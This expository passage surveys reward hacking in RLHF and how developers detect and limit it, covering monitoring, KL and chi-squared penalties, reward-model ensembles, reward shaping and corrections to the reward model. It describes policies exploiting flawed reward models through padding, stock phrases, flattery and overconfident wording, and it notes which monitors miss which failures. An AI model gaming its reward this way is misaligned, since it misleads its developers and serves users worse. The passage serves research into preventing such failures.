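Changing only one feature of a response is difficult because researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it may also correct grammar, add enthusiasm or drop a fact. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives an example in which the user says they feel better when drunk. The better answer begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". When the paraphrase replaced the original, the reward model preferred the other answer. The paper treats this as an error, but a person might find "Wow" flippant in reply to someone with a drinking problem. Researchers can settle whether the reward model was wrong only by having people judge the rewritten pair.

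The RATE method reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RATE-style instructions to lengthen a response, then shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points for the polish that rewriting adds and 0.2 for the extra length. The long rewrite then scores 0.5 points higher than the original, and using that difference to measure the reward for length overstates it. Comparing the long rewrite with a second rewrite of the original length gives the correct 0.2, if both rewrites have the same polish. The correction fails if the second rewrite has side effects of its own.

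In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the long answer to why the Kardashians are famous ended with a point about the importance of images and narratives in modern culture, which the shortened version omitted. A reward model that preferred the long version could have been responding to this extra point as well as to the length.

The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to give more weight to the request in the prompt. Both used Google's Gemma-2-9B. The table gives their accuracy on rewritten answers to general requests.

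| Comparison | Ordinary reward model | Modified reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter versions | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Longer version and a longer version that drifts off topic | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The paper does not say which version counts as correct in the first row, but it is probably the shorter one, because the paper describes the test as one of length bias. If so, the ordinary reward model preferred the longer version about 75% of the time, and the modified model had almost no consistent preference. The sample size is also unclear, because the 100 general requests the paper describes could produce only whole percentages.

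A result near 50% means that a reward model scores the longer version higher on about half the prompts. It could still add a large bonus for length on those prompts and a large penalty on the rest, and PPO would exploit both, so researchers should also report the size of the score difference for each prompt. The second row mixes two features because the off-topic version in the Kardashian example is both longer and less relevant. A reward for length could offset a penalty for drifting off topic.

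Rewriting also tests only the features researchers think of. Repeating the test on the policy's current responses would help, because a feature may affect the reward differently there than on the preference data.

### What developers can track during a run

Once PPO starts, the proxy reward is a poor warning signal because it usually rises whether or not the responses improve. Developers can track several other measures, but each misses some failures.

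| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Average length | Padding or very short answers | False or flattering text of normal length |
| Frequencies of words and other features | Verbal habits and stock phrases | Errors with no fixed wording |
| Score from a second reward model | Errors that only the first reward model makes | Errors that both make |
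| New human labels | Faults that people notice | Faults that people overlook, and small changes |

A sudden jump in KL divergence may mean that training has become unstable. But a harmful habit can spread with little divergence, like the phrase that rose from 2% to 75% of responses with a divergence of only 2.4 nats.

Developers can find habits that nobody predicted by comparing how often each word appears in the policy's and the reference model's responses. With 10,000 responses from each, an increase from 2% to 3% in the share of responses containing a word is about 4.5 times its standard error. Developers comparing thousands of words need a threshold about this high to avoid many false alarms. Counting words works less well for detecting invented facts, because their wording changes from answer to answer.

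Developers can detect chance errors in a reward model by checking it against a second one trained on different comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did by splitting their data. The second model remains an independent check only while it does not influence training. If developers use it to choose the best of 20 checkpoints, they favour checkpoints that it happens to overrate. Using an ensemble of reward models during training is a separate remedy.

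New human labels come closest to measuring the true reward. People can compare the policy's responses with the reference model's to check whether training has helped overall. They can also compare two responses from the current policy to the same prompt, to check whether the reward model still ranks such responses correctly.

The earlier example in which quality depended only on length shows why both matter. The true reward peaked at a mean length of 2, where the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own outputs had fallen to exactly 50%. At a mean length of 3, the policy was getting worse but was still better than the reference model, so comparing the two would not have shown that further training had become harmful. Accuracy won't always be exactly 50% at the peak, because it doesn't measure the size of the differences in quality, but a fall towards 50% is a good reason to stop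 and investigate.

Small samples can detect only large falls. With 400 newly labelled pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A fall from 70% to 50% would be unmistakable. A fall from 70% to 65% between two batches of 400 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points. Getting the standard error of one batch down to a single point takes 2,500 pairs.

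Labelling mistakes make changes in a reward model's accuracy harder to detect. If labellers choose the worse response 20% of the time, regardless of what the reward model prefers, a true accuracy of 70% will appear as 62%. If they consistently prefer the same misleading answers as the reward model, its measured accuracy will be too high, and collecting more of these labels will not correct the error.

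### Checking every answer in a maths run

In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the known solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used this comparison in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* to check a learned reward on every response that a policy produced during training.

Their reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The judge was a language model with about 27 billion parameters. To calibrate it, they fitted a two-parameter adjustment on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The researchers then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps of 256 answers, or 25,600 answers per run. The program checked each answer, but the results were not used in training.

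Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Since both quantities run from 0 to 1, this gap is the reward distortion defined earlier. It was almost constant, so nearly all of the rise in reward reflected a real rise in accuracy. Scores from an ordinary judge built on the same model were 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy.

The researchers also trained policies on the answer key and on random rewards, then tested all of them on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

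| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The calibrated judge worked as well as the answer key. Answers became about 26% longer under the judge and grew by almost the same amount under the answer key, which does not reward length itself. The longer reasoning was therefore probably useful, though a developer who tracked only length might have mistaken it for padding.

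The average gap can be small even when a judge overrates some answers and underrates others, because the errors cancel out. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also grouped the answers by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with its share of correct answers. The average error was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one.

The judge was not well calibrated on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed, it gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps. Right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

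This policy also learned more slowly. After 25 steps, it scored 72.3% on MATH500, almost the same as before training, while a policy trained on the answer key scored 75.0%. After 50 steps, the scores were 74.1% and 75.3%. Smaller score gaps would produce this slowdown, though the judge's ranking errors may have contributed.

The judge's developers produced these results themselves, using one training run per reward and a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. The evidence for stable calibration comes only from a 100-step run on mathematics, which may be too short for the policy to find the judge's weaknesses.

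Developers cannot make the same check for open-ended answers because they have no answer key. Two good letters of condolence may have almost no sentences in common, and readers may disagree about which is better. People could judge the answers instead, but at two minutes each, 25,600 answers would take more than 850 hours. Their judgements would also contain the errors and biases already described. If a program could judge such answers reliably, developers could train on its judgements and would not need a learned reward model.

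Developers could include some questions with known answers and check the reward on those, but the results may not apply to other tasks. Of the answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored above 0.9 before calibration, 87% were correct on mathematics problems but only 74% were correct on programming problems, probably because the judge read the code without running it.

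## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward

Developers can reduce the damage from a flawed reward model without retraining it. They can penalise the policy's distance from the reference model, stop training early, combine the scores of several reward models, or give less extra reward for very high scores. Developers can use these methods without knowing which features the reward model overrates. But because the methods don't separate overrated features from real improvements, they limit both, and each one loses some true reward when the reward model is right.

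### What a KL limit permits

A KL limit sounds strict, but it allows a policy to make rare responses common. Suppose a kind of response makes up a fraction $q$ of the reference model's output, and the policy raises this share to $p$ without changing anything else. Each response of that kind becomes $p/q$ times as probable, and every other response becomes $(1-p)/(1-q)$ times as probable. Averaging the logarithms of these factors over the policy's responses gives

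$$\mathrm{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the share rises from one in 10,000 to one half, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln 5000 + 0.5\ln 0.50005 \approx 4.26 - 0.35 = 3.9 \text{ nats}$$

This is less than the divergence of best-of-1,000 sampling, and about a fifth of the 20 nats at which the gold reward peaked in the earlier worked example. Starting from one in a million would require only 6.2 nats, because the required divergence grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

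With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimal policy makes this change if the rare responses score 0.46 points higher than the rest. Only about six of 30,000 preference pairs would contain such a response, so the reward model's score for half of the policy's output could depend on how people judged those few pairs.

The penalty is the same whether the rare responses are better or worse than the others. If they really are 1 point better, the best policy without a penalty would always use them. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the optimal policy uses them in only 1.5% of its responses and misses almost all of the 1-point gain. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it uses them nearly always, but it would do the same for a flaw that the reward model overrated by a point. The gain that Ackermann and colleagues got from moving the KL reference suggests that an ordinary penalty can limit real improvements in practice.

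Early stopping limits how far the policy moves from the initial model by ending the run, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way. Early stopping is easy to implement, but someone has to judge when quality has peaked. It also stops all learning, so a run that ends before the policy learns to pad its answers may also end before it learns to answer the question fully.

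### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL limit can guarantee a good outcome. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the answer depends largely on how often the reference model's responses have extremely large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as $x$ grows. Normal distributions have light tails.

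For example, suppose that an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ of at least 1. Errors above a threshold $t$ then average $1.5t$. If the policy raises the share of responses above the threshold to $10/t$, the average error rises by about 15 points, whatever the threshold. But a higher threshold costs less divergence, because the policy has to change fewer of its responses:

| Threshold | Share above it, reference model | Share above it, policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average error | Largest rise if errors were normal |
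|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes normal errors with the same standard deviation, 0.87, for which a limit of $K$ nats allows a rise of at most $0.87\sqrt{2K}$.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, it can hardly rise at such a small divergence, so nearly all the gain must be error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but PPO may not find them because it directly reinforces only the responses it samples.

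Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This fits the earlier example, in which independent, normally distributed noise slowed the gain in gold reward but could not reverse it.

The error must be independent of quality here, and averaging zero at every level of quality is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, quality has a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get errors with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. Selecting for a very high score then mostly finds mediocre responses with large positive errors, because these outnumber the excellent ones. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses returns to its starting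 value.

To look for heavy tails, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a language model.

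Random sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out heavy tails in the reward distribution.

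Independent light-tailed errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the two they tested. If dependence is the cause, a KL limit can delay the decline in true reward but cannot prevent it at every distance.

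### A stronger penalty for rare responses

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a different penalty from a new definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the reference model's responses, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference model. Reward hacking in this sense starts later than overoptimisation (at 148 nats instead of 20 in the earlier worked example).

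Let $r$ be this correlation, and let $G$ and $G^*$ be the policy's gains in proxy and true reward, measured in standard deviations of each reward on the reference model's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right]$$

where the average in $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, also runs over prompts. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The average of the remainder can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of its standard deviations, so any larger gain in the proxy must include some gain in true reward.

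Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A response that becomes 5,000 times as probable therefore counts as 8.5 under KL and almost 5,000 under chi-squared. Raising its probability from one in 10,000 to one half gives a KL of 3.9 nats but a $\chi^2$ of about 2,500. According to the theory, the penalty subtracted from the proxy reward should be $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

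In their language-model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true ("gold") reward. The table gives the median gold reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| PPO without a penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
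| PPO with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The experiment gives strong evidence for using some penalty, but only weak evidence for preferring chi-squared over KL. The 0.13-point difference is half the standard deviation of the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. The researchers also chose the best coefficients using the gold reward, which a developer would not have.

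The chi-squared penalty can stop the policy from adopting better answers even when the reward model scores them correctly. In the earlier example, rare answers are truly 1 point better than the rest. When the policy only chooses between these two kinds of answer, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 100 times the increase in the rare answers' share. Using more of them therefore raises the penalized reward only if the coefficient is below 0.01. With a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, the recommended coefficient is 0.6, so the policy would never adopt the better answers. The recommended coefficient falls to zero if the correlation is perfect, but developers have to estimate the correlation from imperfect labels.

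When a policy gives a single reply, a penalty can only apply to its distribution of responses. In tasks with many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different situations, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, this penalty produced a policy better than the starting one, whereas penalties on the actions alone did not. Conversations with several turns could raise the same problem, but their language-model experiment did not include any.

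### Scores from several reward models

Distance penalties ignore whether a particular score is trustworthy. An ensemble of reward models gives some information about this, because disagreement among its members suggests that at least one is wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$: taking their mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean:

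$$r_{\mathrm{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\mathrm{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\mathrm{unc}} = r_{\mathrm{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\mathrm{mean}})^2$$

Suppose one of five reward models greatly overrates a flawed answer, while all five agree about a sound one. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the combined scores are:

| Answer | Individual scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
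|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Sound | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mean still favours the flawed answer, but by much less than the faulty reward model does. The other two methods favour the sound answer.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. The models in each ensemble learned from the same pairs and differed only in their random initialisation and the order of the data.

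In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case scoring and the variance penalty avoided overoptimisation with both clean and noisy labels, but averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two conservative ensemble methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which significantly reduced its gold reward. The ensemble therefore allowed a weaker penalty, so the policy could gain more gold reward.

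Worst-case scoring can favour worse answers even when the reward models are right on average. Suppose an unusual answer is worth 1.0, and the models' scores for it have a standard deviation of 0.5. A familiar answer is worth 0.6, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The unusual answer then scores 0.42 on average and the familiar one 0.48, so training favours the familiar answer even though it is worth 0.4 less. A variance penalty also favours familiar answers, but developers can adjust its strength.

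### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much the reward models in an ensemble differ. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each version was trained on. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task.

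The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. As PPO trained a policy against one reward model, the other models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly differed from that model's. The rankings differed most when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining seeds.

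Eisenstein and colleagues call this combination of similar accuracy and growing disagreement underspecification. It explains why ensembles of reward models from different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles from a single pretraining run. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, ensembles from different seeds produced summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single run and 85.3% for individual reward models. Under PPO, these ensembles also led to overoptimisation least often.

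The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. Policies trained on ensembles then changed in the same direction as those trained on individual members. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers ended up containing lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data, where lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, where a classifier rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

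A larger ensemble would not fix this, because if every member learns the same weight on length, as in the earlier regression example, their scores for a padded answer agree and the variance penalty is close to zero. Members trained on the same pairs can also share chance errors, such as rewarding a rare phrase that labellers happened to favour.

Worst-case scoring has another problem, because training on comparisons does not fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. If one model in the ensemble scores every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, it will usually provide the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like a single reward model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

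Running five reward models also takes more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to estimate uncertainty that needs less of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves memory and computation by having several small output layers share one network, then takes the lowest of their scores. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing most of a network makes shared errors more likely. They also found that taking the lowest score generally worked less well than other ways of combining scores, so its advantage probably depends on the setup.

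### Limiting the reward for very high scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, keep a single reward model but transform its scores before PPO uses them. For each prompt, they generate $M$ responses from the reference model and score them. The policy's reward is then

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

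where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. This reward, which they call Preference As Reward (PAR), is the average predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to one of the reference responses. A single reference response worked about as well as ten, but leaving out the reference entirely worked much worse.

PAR rewards early improvements more than later ones. The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73 when a response goes from matching the reference's score to beating it by 1 point. Going from 5 points above the reference to 6 adds only 0.004. Fu and colleagues chose this shape because they found high scores less trustworthy. In their tests, the predicted preference matched the judgements of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, up to about 0.8. Beyond that, the policy's actual win rate fell.

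Google's Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO, and DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with those it gave before PPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. Min-max scaling rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest rewards so far, and weight averaging merges five reward models into one.

| Method | After one pass through the prompts | At the best checkpoint |
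|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Weight averaging | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

At its best checkpoint, ordinary PPO was as good as PAR, but by the end of the run its answers had become almost worthless. PAR's advantage is that it gives developers more time to stop training. During a second pass through the prompts, PAR's win rate held up while those of min-max scaling and weight averaging fell. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking to appear if training continues for long enough.

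Part of the benefit may come from making the KL penalty relatively stronger. PAR's slope is never more than a quarter, so if the KL coefficient $\beta$ stays the same, each extra point of score offsets at most a quarter as much divergence as before. Min-max scaling has a similar effect. If scores span ten points, it divides every difference by ten, which is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of ordinary PPO.

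They also offer the explanation that large rewards make the value function hard to train and destabilise PPO. In their experiments, GRPO, which has no value function, showed no reward hacking even with unbounded rewards. Some of ordinary PPO's collapse may therefore come from unstable training, which a bounded reward would prevent even if the reward model were perfect.

Limiting the reward does not remove the need for a KL penalty. Suppose a flawed response occurs once in 10,000 responses and scores 6 points above the reference, while every other response scores the same as the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimal policy under PAR still produces the flawed response 68% of the time.

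If high scores are accurate, PAR discards useful information. Two responses that score 4 and 6 points above the reference get rewards of 0.982 and 0.998. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this difference raises the better response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of only 1.4 over the reference model. Kwa and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid very large losses. Chat answers rarely differ this much in value, so capping rewards probably does less harm there.

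### Hedging against a wrong reward

Worst-case scoring considers only the few reward models in the ensemble. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead considers every reward function within a chosen distance of the learned one, and selects the policy whose worst-case average reward is highest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that DRO is too pessimistic. Their method, DRRO, minimises the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy's average reward falls below that of the best policy under the same reward function.

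Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with scores of 1.0 and 0.6, and the errors in the two scores may total up to 1 point. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses the higher-scoring response. In the worst case for DRO, the response that the policy uses more is worth 1 point less than its score. The best protection is $p = 0.5$, the same policy DRO would choose if the two scores were equal.

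For DRRO, the outcome also depends on what the policy could have achieved. If the higher-scoring response is really worth 2.0, a policy loses 1.4 points each time it uses the other one, so its regret is $1.4(1-p)$. If the lower-scoring response is really worth 1.6, the regret is $0.6p$. The worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 0.7$. The DRRO policy therefore uses both responses but still favours the higher-scoring one.

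If the original scores are right, always choosing the better response gives an average of 1.0, while hedging lowers it to 0.88 with DRRO and 0.80 with DRO. Both reductions disappear when the permitted error is small enough, because both methods then always choose the higher-scoring response. With a very large permitted error, DRRO also approaches an even split.

A language model has far too many possible responses for this calculation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by adding a bonus to the scores in GRPO. They do not penalise KL divergence directly. Instead, they increase the permitted error as the policy moves away from the reference model, using a bound on the average error of the reward model:

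$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the size of the error and $\lambda$ can be any positive number. If the errors have heavy tails, the last term is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Kwa and colleagues found that a KL limit can fail under the same condition.

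In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with DRRO, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for DRO. The low result for DRO supports their argument that too much pessimism can be worse than no protection. Because DRRO uses GRPO for training, its gain of 0.16 over ordinary GRPO is the fairest measure of what it contributes. But these are peak values, and a developer without a gold model would still have to decide when to stop training.

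## Correcting the reward model

Penalties and ensembles limit the damage a flawed reward model can do, but they don't fix its flaws. Developers can also correct the reward model itself by removing its reward for spurious features or retraining it on responses from the current policy.

### Removing a spurious feature

One approach is to change the training data. Tie training uses pairs of equal quality, and Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Tianqi Liu and others (2025) add pairs that combine a prompt with responses written for other prompts. They label these pairs by the rule that a response written for another prompt loses.

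For example, a question about boiling eggs might come with a short answer about eggs, which is preferred, and a long, neatly formatted essay on Roman history. With random matching, the preferred response is as likely to be shorter as longer, so rewarding length raises the average loss on these pairs.

The rule can fail when two prompts are similar, since an answer to "How long should I boil an egg?" may also suit "How do I boil an egg?" Training on mismatched pairs also cannot remove the reward model's reliance on features tied to the prompt. For example, praise for a user's poem appears only in responses to that poem, so the reward model can treat praise as a sign of relevance.

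Another approach changes the reward model's architecture. ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and others, gives the model separate outputs for length and content so that PPO can use only the content score. It is hard to decide what a content score should measure once length is excluded.

In the earlier regression example, the reward model's estimate was $0.43m + 0.29l$, where $m$ was a noisy reading of quality and $l$ was length. Deleting the length term leaves $0.43m$, which ranks 75% of pairs correctly but still correlates with length, because better answers tend to be longer. Removing that correlation requires a score of $0.43m - 0.21l$, which penalises length. This score ranks 69.2% of the original pairs correctly, compared with 77.3% for the full estimate. If longer answers become worse, it ranks 77.2% correctly, compared with 66.7% for the full estimate. Removing the correlation therefore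 protects against padding but penalises answers that are longer for good reason.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the preference data and the architecture but change how much each pair counts. They start with a trained reward model and sample many slightly different settings of its parameters. If the settings that fit a training pair better also do better on some benchmark, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark result. They call the measure of this effect a susceptibility:

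$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair lowers the benchmark loss.

The researchers then choose a change in the benchmark losses and calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it. Suppose three pairs have susceptibilities of −2, −1 and 1, and the goal is to lower the loss by 0.6. The smallest adjustment changes their weights by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. They then retrain the reward model with the new weights.

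They tested this method, called patterning, on a reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The target came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The right answer has the richer style in "easy" pairs, the wrong answer has it in "hard" pairs, and the styles match in "normal" pairs. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

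| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 target losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 target losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The version with three targets was designed to lower the loss on hard pairs and raise it on easy pairs, and it did both. Accuracy on normal pairs hardly changed, so the reward model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. The version with 15 targets had separate targets for subjects such as chat and code. It improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was not used to set the targets.

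Patterning also makes it possible to trace some side effects. In the first version, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. The weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the weights reflect properties of the data.

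These figures measure the reward model's accuracy on fixed responses, which Malik and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of PPO results. A correction can also change a policy in ways that no fixed set of responses would show.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. They used an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from its score, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

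| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence was uninformative. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, probably because a multiple-choice answer needs little text.

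A length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain", and reward models tend to favour confident wording, so training with the penalty can replace a bias towards long answers with a bias towards confident ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

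The experiment provides weaker evidence about how a well-chosen correction would behave, because the researchers set the length penalty in advance instead of estimating how strongly the reward model favoured length. If the penalty was larger than that bias, training rewarded brevity, and some of the lost accuracy came from the excess.

The covariance identity explains why changes in length affect other features. Suppose the features of the reference model's responses are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with a weight of $a$ on length. Removing the length term changes the optimal policy's average of any feature $f$ by

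$$\Delta_f = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(f,\ \text{length})$$

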